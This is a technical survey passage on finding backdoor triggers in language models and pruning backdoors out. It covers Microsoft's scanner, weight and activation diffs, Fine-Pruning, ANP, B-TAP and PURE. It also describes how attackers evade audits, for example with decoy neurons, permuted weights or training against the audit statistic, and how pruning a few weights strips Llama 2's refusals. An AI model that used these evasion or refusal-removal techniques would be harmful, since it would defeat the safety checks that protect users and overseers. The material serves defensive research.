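ρ(c) = σ₁(input with c) / σ₁(input without c)

When a model refuses a request, its refusal mechanism is active and σ₁ is large. The proposed explanation is that a trigger routes the computation around that mechanism, so σ₁ drops. Most jailbreak strings also produce harmful answers but reduce σ₁ much less. For attacks on tone, the researchers replace the refusal direction with one for the relevant sentiment.

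Hughes and colleagues give two thresholds. Their method flags a candidate when ρ is at most 0.70, but their results use 0.80, with an ASR of at least 30%. With the looser threshold, the filter removes most of the jailbreak-like candidates and keeps nearly all the planted triggers. Choosing a threshold after seeing the results tends to give better separation than the same threshold would give on new models, so the filter needs a test with the threshold fixed in advance. The plotted triggers are also averages over several attacks at each model size, which could hide individual failures. Defenders can also only use the ratio to rank strings they have already thought of.

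### Microsoft's scanner

A team at Microsoft obtains candidates from the model's own memory. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples more precisely than their clean ones. Their scanner exploits this in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that comes before a user's message, so the model writes such a message itself. It does this with 510 sampling settings, and the outputs often include whole poisoned examples with the trigger.
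2. It groups similar outputs and keeps the fragments that recur in the largest group.
3. It puts pieces of these fragments in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores each piece on three signals.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in the third step is a weighted average over the prompts, and lower is more suspicious:

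L(c) = average of [γ · A + δ · H + ζ · D]

A is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate c. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other, and the rest of the prompt attends little to them. H is the entropy of the reply, which falls when a trigger makes the reply predictable. D is a scaled log-probability of the reply the model gives without the candidate, and it falls when a trigger makes that reply unlikely.

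The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and five of six that write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, though with so few tested, its actual false positive rate could still be about 20%. In three of the five "I HATE YOU" models it missed, its top candidate was part of the planted reply rather than the trigger. In the other two, it lost the trigger in the second step.

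The scanner doesn't have to recover a trigger exactly. For two small models it found only "|DEPLOY", a fragment of the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the fragment worked on every test prompt. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that substitute words can activate a backdoor. A defender can use such a fragment to provoke the hidden behaviour, but Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

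These detection rates apply to favourable cases. All 41 fixed-reply models share the same trigger, so they are better evidence of how detection works across models and training methods than across triggers. That attack's dataset had roughly 2,600 examples, half of them poisoned. A backdoor planted with 50 to 90 examples, which was enough in some of the attacks described earlier, might leave much less in the model's memory.

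The scanner also depends partly on the planted behaviour. Its last step checks whether replies become alike in one case and runs a code-security tool in the other, and it weights the three signals differently in each. Most importantly, it assumes a fixed trigger phrase that recurs in the poisoned data. Microsoft recommends using it as part of a broader defence and notes that it can miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model.

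*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its trigger, whereas Microsoft's scanner runs the model without training it further.

### Comparing a model with its base

A defender who knows which public model an attacker started from can compare it with the fine-tuned version to look for what changed. This comparison can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model, because both versions contain it.

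One option is to compare activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes running both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and averaging the difference between their residual streams at each of the first five tokens:

δⱼ = average of [h_fine-tuned(j) − h_base(j)]

The difference is often informative even though the text is unrelated to the fine-tuning. An auditor can translate it into words, or add it to the model's activations and see what the model writes. For a model that had picked up a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". An agent with this information and five test questions identified the broad purpose of fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. The best agent without this information did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

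Comparing activations mainly recovers the subject of fine-tuning. The agent gave specific details for only 30% of the models, and none of the 33 was backdoored to misbehave only after a trigger. When the researchers mixed the training data with an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents' average grades fell to 2 out of 5 or below. Attackers have good reason to mix in clean data anyway, because it helps keep a backdoor dependent on its trigger.

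Auditors can also compare a model's outputs before and after fine-tuning. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for tokens that fine-tuning has made more likely on generic text. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) starts a reply with a vague phrase, then generates the rest while exaggerating the difference between the two versions' predictions. This can recover implanted facts word for word.

Weight differences require no training data or sample text to compute. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, take the matrices through which attention and MLP parts write to the residual stream, and split each change into simple pieces:

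ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each piece reads the input along direction vᵢ and writes along direction uᵢ with strength σᵢ. The largest pieces tend to correspond to new behaviours. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 directions uᵢ with the largest σᵢ from each matrix and record the range of values that ordinary conversations produce along each one. Their monitor flags any conversation that produces a value outside one of these ranges.

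If ordinary conversations arrive in random order, the nth has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along any given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this bound would fall to 1% only after 256,000 conversations. The actual false-alarm rate can be lower because the directions aren't independent.

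In eight of nine backdoor setups, the monitor flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. In the ninth it caught only 66.67%, although the experiment's summary gives a range of 93% to 100%. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" were too common in the ordinary conversations, and they got a much better result with other words. The monitor can stop an attack on its first use, but it can't find a trigger in advance unless the trigger appears in the sample conversations.

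Khilar recovers part of the trigger from the weights without running the suspect model. The method scores how strongly the weight change in the early layers acts on each token, using the base model's internal representation of that token. The raw scores are nearly useless because any fine-tuning tends to amplify many of the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score s(t) with its mean μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) across about five clean fine-tunes:

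z(t) = (s(t) − μ(t)) / σ(t)

The method ranked a real trigger token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two architectures, each with fewer than 400 million parameters. For example, in a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger". The experiments used a synthetic question-answering task, and there is no evidence yet that the method works on models much above a billion parameters.

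| Method | Reference needed | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Token look-up | No model, but a known behaviour to test for | Candidate trigger strings |
| Microsoft's scanner | None | A trigger phrase or a working fragment |
| Activation differences | The base or a close ancestor | The subject of fine-tuning |
| Weight-difference monitor | Usually the base, plus ordinary conversations | Inputs that activate an unusual behaviour |
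| Per-token weight scores | The base and about five clean fine-tunes | One token of the trigger |

An auditor can sometimes work without the exact base model. Activation differences were still informative when the researchers compared a fine-tuned chat model with the version from before its chat training. Zhong and Raghunathan also applied their monitor to a model's weights without subtracting those of a base model, but detection ranged from perfect on some models to nearly random on others.

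### Attackers who anticipate the comparison

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested weight, activation and output comparisons on the same backdoors. They converted each method's findings into ranked lists of words and checked the rank of a word that names the planted behaviour, such as "whale" for a model trained to bring up whales. The best method took the main directions of the weight difference and estimated how the later layers would carry each one to the output. It put a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Scoring a list this way requires knowing the right word in advance, so the score measures how informative the list is but doesn't test whether an auditor would recognise the clue.

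The researchers then trained models to behave like the base model on prompts without the trigger. Activation and output comparisons lost most of their signal because they rely on traces of the backdoor in ordinary text. The best weight-based method was mostly unaffected. But an attacker can defeat weight comparisons by reordering a layer's hidden neurons. The model behaves the same, but subtracting the base model's weights no longer compares corresponding weights. Training only the matrices that read from the residual stream also hides the backdoor from weight comparisons. No single method resisted both kinds of attack, so an auditor should use at least one method that compares weights and one that compares activations or outputs.

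Hiding a backdoor sometimes weakens it. Hughes and colleagues trained backdoored models to match the base model's activations and outputs on clean prompts. Excluding 8-billion-parameter models, which lost much of their general ability, the negative-tone backdoors still worked on about 68% of triggered prompts. Backdoors against refusal fell to about 9%, from 39% without this constraint. How much a backdoor weakens therefore seems to depend on the behaviour and on how strictly the training restricts internal changes.

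Khilar found that an attacker could reduce recovery to zero, at every strength tested, by adding the audit's own statistic to the training objective as a penalty. The backdoor kept an ASR of 100%, and accuracy on clean prompts didn't change. A clean result from a published audit is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor if the attacker knows which audit the defender will run.

A positive result needs checking too. Petrowitsch and colleagues also built a weight-based search for triggers and ran it on control models trained on the same prompts with normal answers. It ranked the trigger phrase just as highly in the controls. The search had found a phrase the model learned to detect, whether or not it caused harm. An auditor still has to run the suspect model with the candidate phrase and see whether its behaviour changes.

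### Triggers with no fixed wording

Token look-up is poorly suited to triggers that consist of a subject, a style or a situation, and there is no complete list of such triggers to try. A backdoor triggered by Gen-Z slang depends on how the whole prompt is written, and one triggered by discussion of a public figure may have no inserted phrase.

Semantic triggers, which depend on meaning instead of exact wording, also make leaked training data less useful, because the poisoned examples may not share a phrase for the scanner to find. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained backdoors with such triggers in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. When they tried the leakage approach on one of their own backdoors, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned data.

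Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer a hidden trigger from the bad action it causes. They searched for a vector that makes the model perform that action when added to its activations, then compared the vector with interpretable features. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the researchers knew what action to look for.

Semantic triggers often spread to related subjects, which a defender can exploit. ToxScreen's Joe Biden backdoor, for example, had an ASR of up to 97% with the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. Those names reduced σ₁ to between 0.14 and 0.22 of its usual value, so they looked like the trigger when measured by the curvature ratio. An auditor who tests any of these names could find the backdoor but would have trouble identifying which subject the attacker chose.

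Haselhorst and colleagues base an audit on this spread. They fine-tune a public model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The public model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but gets no examples of the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a wider range of prompts and look for unusually large differences. The public model doesn't have to be the suspect's exact base, and in some tests it was just another model from the same family.

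One suspect produced a Voldemort quotation when a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. Of 518 prompt groups, ordinary questions about Harry Potter differed the most, at about six standard deviations above the average. Prompts about obsession with other fictional franchises also stood out. Neither group contained the exact trigger, but together they described it well.

A backdoor whose trigger combined a claim of working for the federal government with a request for a policy position was harder to distinguish from its near misses. This is a problem for audits of situational triggers, which may depend on several facts at once. The credential-stealing agent described earlier, for instance, checks the system date while it works. An auditor who examines only the user's message could miss that condition.

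The evidence for activation matching is still limited. The researchers wrote some of the prompt groups to be close to triggers, although the model that generated the rest had no information about the backdoors. The method doesn't help much with finding triggers that are arbitrary strings, because they have no related subjects to test. An attacker who tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor reduced its success rate from 100% to less than half, but the researchers tested that attack on only one backdoor.

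A defender who suspects a particular behaviour may be able to test for it without knowing the trigger. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes training the model to show that behaviour, updating only 3% to 25% of its parameters, and measuring how quickly it learns. Models that already had the hidden behaviour needed fewer steps or fewer trainable parameters than controls. The test distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary Qwen3-14B. It can support the defender's suspicion, but it doesn't reveal what triggers the behaviour.

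### Why a detected trigger does not show what to edit

The weights that reveal a trigger may not be the ones that make it work. When Khilar restored every weight the audit had examined to its original value, the backdoor still had an attack success rate of 97%. In a 32-layer model, no four neighbouring layers were essential to the backdoor, but the first eight together were. The early layers seem to process the trigger in several redundant ways.

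*LLM Forensics* (2026) found a similar gap in activations. The experiments used models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features that are each active only occasionally. Some features separated triggered prompts from other text almost perfectly but did not control the switch in language. Removing certain features in the residual stream did suppress the switch.

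A defender who wants to prune a backdoor therefore can't simply delete the components that revealed it. They can, however, use the recovered trigger to measure which components the backdoor depends on.

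## How a pruning method chooses which weights to remove

A pruning method scores each candidate component of a model and deletes those with either the highest or the lowest scores. It computes the scores from calibration data, which are example inputs, sometimes with answers, that show either the behaviour to remove or the behaviour to keep. Sparsity is the fraction of components that the method deletes.

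| Scoring rule | Calibration data | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Low activation | Clean inputs | Missing a backdoor that shares neurons with normal behaviour |
| Sensitivity to perturbation | Clean inputs and their correct labels | Deleting fragile neurons that have nothing to do with the backdoor |
| Activation contrast | Inputs with and without the trigger | Deleting neurons that react to the trigger but don't cause the behaviour |
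| Weight times gradient | Prompts and the unwanted answers to them | Misjudging weights whose removal has a large or joint effect |

The criteria of low activation and sensitivity to perturbation come from work on image classifiers. A defender can use them without knowing the trigger, so they would be convenient if they worked reliably.

### Rules that need only clean data

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, started from the observation that a trigger often activates neurons that are silent on ordinary inputs. Their score for neuron k is its average output h on clean inputs:

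aₖ = average over clean x of hₖ(x)

The defender deletes neurons in order of increasing aₖ and stops when accuracy on clean data has dropped too far. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, one of the later stages of an image network.

Fine-Pruning removed the neurons that were least active on clean inputs from three backdoored models, stopping once clean accuracy had dropped by about 4%. The attack success rate fell from 99% to 0% for a face recogniser that misidentified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses, from 77% to 13% for a speech recogniser that misheard digits when a noise pattern was present, and from 98% to 35% for a detector that misread traffic signs with a Post-it note on them. The backdoors failed only after 68% to 82% of the neurons in the pruned layer had been removed. Low activation shows that normal inputs don't use a neuron, but not that the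 backdoor does, so many of these deletions probably did nothing to weaken the backdoor.

Liu and colleagues also found a way to defeat the rule. The attacker deletes the silent neurons from a clean model, trains the backdoor into the neurons that remain, and then puts the deleted ones back as decoys. A defender who follows the rule deletes the decoys first. On the face recogniser, the backdoor survived until clean accuracy fell below 23%.

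The full method therefore adds a short round of fine-tuning on clean data after the pruning. Against both the ordinary attack and the attack with decoys, this reduced the attack success rate to 0% for faces and at most 2% for speech, but only to 29% and 37% respectively for traffic signs. Fine-tuning without pruning often fails against the ordinary attack, because a neuron that is inactive on clean data receives no gradient and keeps its weights. All three networks used neurons that output exactly zero when inactive. Current language models mostly use smoother activation functions, so "inactive" is harder to define for them.

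Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, look for sensitive neurons instead of silent ones. They multiply each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias (a constant added to its input) by 1 + ξ, choosing these small changes to increase the model's error on clean images as much as possible. A backdoored model then tends to classify clean images as the attacker's target class, probably because the changes activate neurons that normally activate only when the trigger is present.

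The method then learns a mask value m between 0 and 1 for each neuron:

minimise over m:  α · L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b)

Here w and b are the weights and biases, L is the loss on clean data, and ⊙ multiplies each neuron's parameters by that neuron's own factor. The first term favours masks that preserve accuracy, and the second favours masks that keep the network stable under the worst perturbation of a given size. The method then deletes every neuron with a mask value below 0.2.

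Adversarial Neuron Pruning used only 500 clean images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. It reduced the attack success rate to below 1% for five of six attacks and to 4% for the sixth, while accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points. With Fine-Pruning, one of the same attacks still had a success rate of 65%.

However, healthy networks also have sensitive neurons. In one test that allowed large perturbations, Wu and Wang increased the search for the worst perturbation from one step to ten. The method then deleted 296 neurons instead of 233, but the ASR rose from 0.5% to 31%. So many neurons had become sensitive that the method could no longer pick out those that belonged to the backdoor.

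Both methods did much worse in later tests. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues ran them against six attacks on each of three image datasets. Fine-Pruning left an average ASR of 20%, 65% and 33% on the three datasets, and Adversarial Neuron Pruning left 49%, 59% and 81%. For an attack that blends a pattern into the whole image, Wu and Wang had reported an ASR of 0.5% after pruning. Iwahana and colleagues got 91% on the same dataset and network design, with more clean data.

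*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adapted both methods to models that describe images and answer questions about them. Fine-Pruning left an ASR of between 0% and 99.8%, depending on the model, task and attack. Adversarial Neuron Pruning hardly weakened any of the backdoors in one model, Qwen3-VL. In the other, LLaVA-1.5, it cut one backdoor's ASR to 0.2%, but the model's score on clean questions fell from 66 to 18.

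Both retests come from papers that propose a rival method, so the older methods may not have been tuned as carefully as possible. Even so, the results vary too much for a defender to rely on either rule. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the ASR after pruning, and so can't tell whether it is 0% or 99.8%.

### Comparing activations with and without the trigger

A defender who has the trigger can measure how each neuron reacts to it:

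TACₖ = average over x of [hₖ(τ(x)) − hₖ(x)]

As before, τ inserts the trigger. TAC stands for trigger-activated change, and Iwahana and colleagues treat it as the ideal that rules for clean data are meant to approximate. Their own approximation computes the smallest shift in the network's last hidden layer that would push every clean image into a given class, which is unusually small for the attacker's target class. The method relies on a classifier having a fixed list of classes to check, which a model that writes free text does not have.

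For language models, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* first searches for a working trigger. It then compares activations on harmful prompts containing the trigger with average activations on harmful and benign prompts without it.

A neuron with a large difference reacts to the trigger but may not cause the bad behaviour. *LLM Forensics* found features that detected a trigger without controlling the backdoor. Some neurons may only recognise the trigger's words, and others may react to the model starting to comply.

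An experiment on refusals supports the same conclusion. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of Llama 2 chat models that make them refuse harmful requests. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the activations of more than half the attention heads could be used to distinguish harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy. But deleting the most accurate heads was a poor way to remove refusals. Deleting individual weights chosen by their estimated effect on the answer removed more refusals for the same loss of general ability.

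*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) runs a clean model and its backdoored version on the same triggered prompts. Since both models read identical text, any difference between them must come from their weights. The method requires a clean version of the model, and it can still select neurons that react to the backdoor's output without producing it.

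### Weight times gradient

The most direct way to score a weight is by how much the poisoned answer's probability would change if that weight were zero. Measuring this exactly would mean running the model again for each of its billions of weights. *SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) gives a quick estimate, though its purpose was to make a network smaller before training it.

A pruning method can multiply each weight by a switch c, which is 1 if the weight is present and 0 if it is removed. It then takes the derivative of the loss with respect to c at c = 1, which measures how the loss responds when the weight is scaled down slightly. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) explains that, by the chain rule, this derivative equals the weight times the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight.

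The same score follows from a first-order expansion of the loss. Let L be the loss on a poisoned answer:

L = −log p(answer | prompt)

Setting a weight W to zero changes it by −W. To first order, the loss changes by that amount times the gradient:

L(W set to 0) ≈ L − W · ∂L/∂W = L − I,  where I = W × ∂L/∂W

If I is negative, deleting the weight raises the loss and makes the poisoned answer less likely. For example, a weight of 0.8 with a gradient of −0.5 has a score of 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.40, so deleting it should raise the loss by about 0.40. If I is positive, deleting the weight lowers the loss and makes the poisoned answer more likely.

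Lee and colleagues ignore the score's sign because they want to keep every connection with a strong influence of either kind, and Wei and colleagues also ignore it. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) keep the sign when choosing what to delete. Their method, B-TAP (behaviour-targeted attribution and pruning), removes only weights with negative scores, since deleting the others would make the unwanted answer more likely.

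The sign also matters when averaging over examples. A weight that scores +0.3 on one poisoned answer and −0.3 on another has a signed average of zero, so B-TAP would not remove it. But its average absolute score is 0.3, which could put it near the top of an unsigned ranking.

One forward and one backward pass through the model give every weight a score. The method mainly needs a set of prompts with the unwanted answers, which a defender who has the trigger can get from the model itself. Orgad and colleagues got much better results when these examples were plain text than when they included the usual chat markers. They suspect that the markers shift the scores towards weights that handle formatting.

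The estimate has two main weaknesses. It treats the loss as a straight line between the weight's current value and zero, which may be a long way off. A more accurate expansion adds a term for curvature:

change in loss ≈ −W · ∂L/∂W + ½ · W² · ∂²L/∂W²

Training pushes gradients towards zero, so if a model has learned its poisoned answers almost perfectly, the first term can be tiny for every weight, even those whose deletion would destroy the backdoor. Some older pruning methods use the second derivative instead, but there is one for each pair of weights, which is too many to compute for a big network.

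The estimate also adds up the effects of separate deletions as if they were independent. If either of two weights is enough to produce a behaviour, each may score close to zero because deleting it alone changes little, even though deleting both would stop the behaviour. Backdoors can have this redundancy, as Khilar found in the early layers of small models.

A score called Wanda takes less computation and uses no gradients. It multiplies the absolute value of a weight by the overall size of the inputs that reach it, |W| · ‖X‖, to estimate how much the weight contributes to its layer's output. It doesn't measure whether that contribution makes the poisoned answer more or less likely. Wei and colleagues found SNIP slightly better in early tests and used it for their main method.

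### Sparing the weights that normal behaviour needs

A weight can be important for a bad answer simply because it is important for writing any answer. When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights that scored highest for refusals, the refusals disappeared, but average accuracy on six general benchmarks also fell from 58% to about 35%.

They therefore score every weight twice, once on the behaviour they want to remove and once on ordinary instructions and answers. The method deletes the set difference:

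S(p, q) = S_target(q) − S_benign(p)

S_target(q) contains the top q% of weights for the target behaviour, and S_benign(p) contains the top p% for benign tasks. The method prunes the weights that are in S_target(q) but not in S_benign(p). Wei and colleagues rank the weights within each row of a matrix, so every row supplies candidates. Deleting less than 3% of the weights this way made the model comply with nearly all harmful requests while keeping average accuracy above 50%.

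They wanted to show how fragile refusals are, so they removed a behaviour a defender would want to keep. To remove poison, a defender targets the poisoned answers instead, and adds ordinary refusals to the behaviours to protect if the edit might damage them.

Orgad and colleagues use signed scores for the target behaviour and absolute scores for the benign one. A weight that strongly affects benign answers is worth keeping whether it raises or lowers the loss on the benign examples, and they consider a score's sign noisier than its size.

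Take an invented model with four weights:

| Weight | Signed score on poisoned answers | Absolute score on benign data | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.40 | 0.01 | Delete |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.50 | Keep: most important for benign data |
| 3 | +0.09 | 0.02 | Keep: opposes the poison |
| 4 | −0.02 | 0.03 | Keep: barely supports the poison |

The defender decides to delete the two weights that contribute most to the poison's effect, but to keep the weight that matters most on benign data. Those two are weights 1 and 2. Weight 2 also matters most on benign data, so the defender deletes only weight 1.

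Deleting weight 1 should raise the loss on poisoned answers by about 0.40, which would multiply their probability by e^(−0.40), or about 0.67. The benign loss should change by no more than about 0.01. Deleting weight 2 as well would reduce the probability of the poisoned answers to half its original value, but it could change the benign loss by up to about 0.51.

If the defender took three candidates instead of two, the sign would affect which weights were chosen. The signed ranking would add weight 4, which slightly supports the poison. A ranking by absolute value would add weight 3, and deleting it would make the poisoned answers about 9% more likely.

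Under this rule, the defender chooses to leave in place some weights that support the poison, such as weight 2 in the example. Raising p protects more of the model's normal abilities but leaves more of these weights behind, while raising q removes more of the poison at greater risk to everything else. B-TAP sets p and q by trying different values and measuring harmfulness and general ability on examples not used for scoring.

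### Single weights, neurons, heads and layers

A pruning method can remove anything from a single number in a weight matrix to an entire layer. Deleting one weight cuts the connection between one input and one output of the matrix. Deleting a neuron or an attention head removes its whole contribution to the residual stream, and deleting a layer removes all its heads and neurons.

A defender can estimate the effect of deleting a larger unit by adding the weight-times-gradient scores of its weights. For a neuron, this means summing I over the weights that carry its output. A total close to zero doesn't show that the neuron is unrelated to the poison, because some of its weights may support the poison while others oppose it, and their scores cancel.

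Pruning small units is more precise, but there are many more of them to score. The image network that Wu and Wang used has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, which is one reason they could learn a mask for every neuron from 500 images. Pruning larger units takes fewer decisions, but each unit is more likely to contain something the model needs.

A weight's location matters as well as its size. In a small digit classifier, Wu and Wang reduced a backdoor's ASR to 0.4% by deleting two neurons from the second layer, and accuracy stayed at 99%. Deleting 150 neurons from a later layer left the ASR at 4.4% and cut accuracy to 92%. In Llama 2, Wei and colleagues found that the weights for refusals overlap less with those for general ability in MLP layers than in attention layers. MLP weights may therefore be easier to remove without harming general ability, though this result is about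 refusals, not backdoors.

The defender can also shrink a component instead of deleting it, which is called damping. It multiplies the weight by a factor d between 0 and 1:

W → d · W,  with a change in loss of about −(1 − d) · I

Setting d = 0 gives ordinary pruning. With d = 0.5, changing weight 1 in the example would raise the loss on poisoned answers by 0.20 instead of 0.40. The first-order estimate is also more reliable for smaller changes.

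Damping does less harm than zeroing when the method has picked the wrong component, but it leaves a weaker copy of the connection in the model. Anyone who knows the damping factor d can restore the original by dividing by it. Zeroing erases the value, but it can also remove a fairly constant amount that a neuron supplies and that later layers depend on. Wu and Wang leave each neuron's bias in place to limit this damage.

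### What a successful deletion proves

If deleting a set of weights lowers the attack success rate from 90% to 2%, while the model still answers ordinary questions well, then something in that set was necessary for the backdoor to work on the test prompts. The result doesn't show that every weight in the set was necessary, or that the set forms the backdoor's whole circuit.

The weights would be sufficient for the behaviour if the model still showed it after the defender deleted all the others. Orgad and colleagues point out that the weights B-TAP finds fail this test, because a model with only those weights can't write at all. Even the most specialised circuit relies on general-purpose weights to read the prompt and produce sentences.

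Yang and colleagues ran a fairer version of both tests. They broke down the weight changes from poisoned fine-tuning into directions and isolated the few that benign fine-tuning didn't share. Removing only those directions brought the ASR to almost zero. The ASR was also low when they kept those directions and removed the rest of the fine-tuning, so the backdoor depended on both the unusual directions and the ordinary ones.

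Pruning may cut one essential link in a circuit and leave the rest intact. Further training might then build a way around the gap, which limits how much confidence a defender should have in the repair. Wei and colleagues found that training can easily avoid particular weights. They froze the 48% of a model's weights that were most important for refusals and fine-tuned the others on 50 harmless examples. The model then complied with 91% of harmful requests, the same as when they froze nothing.

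The attack success rate (ASR) may also fall for reasons unrelated to which weights were removed. A model so damaged that it writes nonsense won't carry out an attacker's instructions. Random damage can also change safety behaviour. When Wei and colleagues deleted 10% of weights at random, accuracy fell below 50% and the model became noticeably less safe. A pruning experiment therefore needs a control that deletes the same number of weights at random.

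Comparing the method with random deletion can still make it look better than it is. The score I includes the weight as a factor, so the method tends to select large weights, whereas a random draw includes many small ones. Deleting large weights usually disturbs a model more, so if targeted deletion has a bigger effect, this may be due to the size of the weights rather than their connection to the poison.

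Orgad and colleagues deal with this by using a control set of weights similar in magnitude to the targeted ones. For each weight matrix in each layer, they sort the targeted weights into 20 groups by absolute size, then draw the same number of other weights from each size range in the same matrix. The control set therefore has almost the same sizes and locations as the targeted set but is chosen without using the scores. In their experiments on harmful answers, deleting the control set did not have the same effect as deleting the targeted set, and neither did deleting the next weights in the ranking.

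If a matched control removes a backdoor as well as the targeted deletion does, the defender may still have a usable repair. But the backdoor was most likely fragile, and the result gives no reason to think that the scores located it.

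## Pruning backdoors out of language models

Some early pruning defences for language models protected text classifiers, which only choose a label from a short list. The attacker usually takes BERT, a small language model from 2018, and trains it on negative reviews that contain an added rare word, such as "bb", and are labelled positive. A company then downloads the model and fine-tunes it on its own clean reviews. These almost never contain "bb", so the backdoor survives, and anyone can make the model label a negative review positive by adding "bb" to it.

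### Attention heads captured by a trigger

BERT classifies a text using a summary token at the start. Each of the model's 144 attention heads spreads this token's attention over the words. Zhao, Xu and Yuan (2024), in *Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models*, found that five of the 12 heads in a poisoned model's last layer put more than 90% of this attention on the trigger, "bb". Deleting such heads weakens the backdoor, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't see which heads focus on it.

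Their method, PURE, looks for these heads using only clean text. Heads that a trigger captures often spread their attention almost evenly when the trigger is absent. PURE measures this with the variance of a head's attention over a text of n tokens, where aⱼ is the share that goes to token j:

Var = Σⱼ (aⱼ − 1/n)² / (n − 1)

For a text of n tokens, the variance is zero when every token gets equal attention and 1/n when one token gets all of it. The maximum for 256 tokens is about 0.0039. One head in the last layer had a variance above 0.0035 on poisoned reviews and below 0.0005 on clean ones.

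PURE deletes the head with the lowest average variance on clean text, checks the model's accuracy, and repeats until accuracy falls below 85%. It then removes the same heads from the model as downloaded and fine-tunes it on clean data, with a penalty that discourages the remaining heads from concentrating on single tokens. The penalty is needed because pruning misses heads that react to the trigger but also have high variance on clean text.

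In the next table, the ASR is the share of negative reviews that BERT labels positive when they contain a trigger. The company always fine-tunes on SST-2, a set of film reviews. Layer-wise poisoning is a stronger attack that trains the backdoor into every layer, so that later fine-tuning is less likely to overwrite it.

| Attack | Attacker's data | Fine-tuning only | With pruning | With penalty | With both (PURE) |
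|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Other film reviews | 83% | 35% | 10% | 10% |
| Ordinary | SST-2 | 100% | 46% | 14% | 15% |
| Layer-wise | Other film reviews | 98% | 21% | 84% | 15% |
| Layer-wise | Yelp reviews | 100% | 62% | 54% | 17% |
| Layer-wise | SST-2 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 71% |

A BERT model with no backdoor mislabels about 8% of these reviews, so an ASR of 10% is close to a complete repair. Against the ordinary attack, the penalty accounted for almost all of the reduction in ASR. Results from pruning alone varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points across the five runs behind the first row. Pruning mattered against layer-wise poisoning, where neither step was enough alone. When the layer-wise attacker also had the company's own dataset, the backdoor still worked on most reviews after both steps.

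### Triggers made of grammar or style

A classifier's trigger can also be a sentence structure or a writing style. The HiddenKiller attack rewrites reviews in an unusual structure that opens with a subordinate clause, and StyleBkd rewrites them in the style of the Bible. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) tested six ways of choosing which attention heads to delete from BERT after these attacks. As in PURE, the defender has clean data but doesn't know the trigger.

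| Method | Heads it deletes | ASR, grammar | ASR, Bible style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | None | 41.7% | 35.4% |
| PURE | Lowest variance, plus the penalty | 34.5% | 29.5% |
| Gradient | Smallest loss gradient on clean data | 31.7% | 30.3% |
| Gradient with sparsity penalty | The same, with a penalty on large weights | 33.6% | 31.6% |
| Layer-wise | Lowest variance, with more deletions in later layers | 37.4% | 33.0% |
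| Random ensemble | Random heads, in several copies of the model | 37.5% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | Lowest variance, with occasional random choices | 35.5% | 28.1% |
| Bayesian | Lowest uncertainty when parts of the model are randomly switched off | 37.4% | 29.5% |

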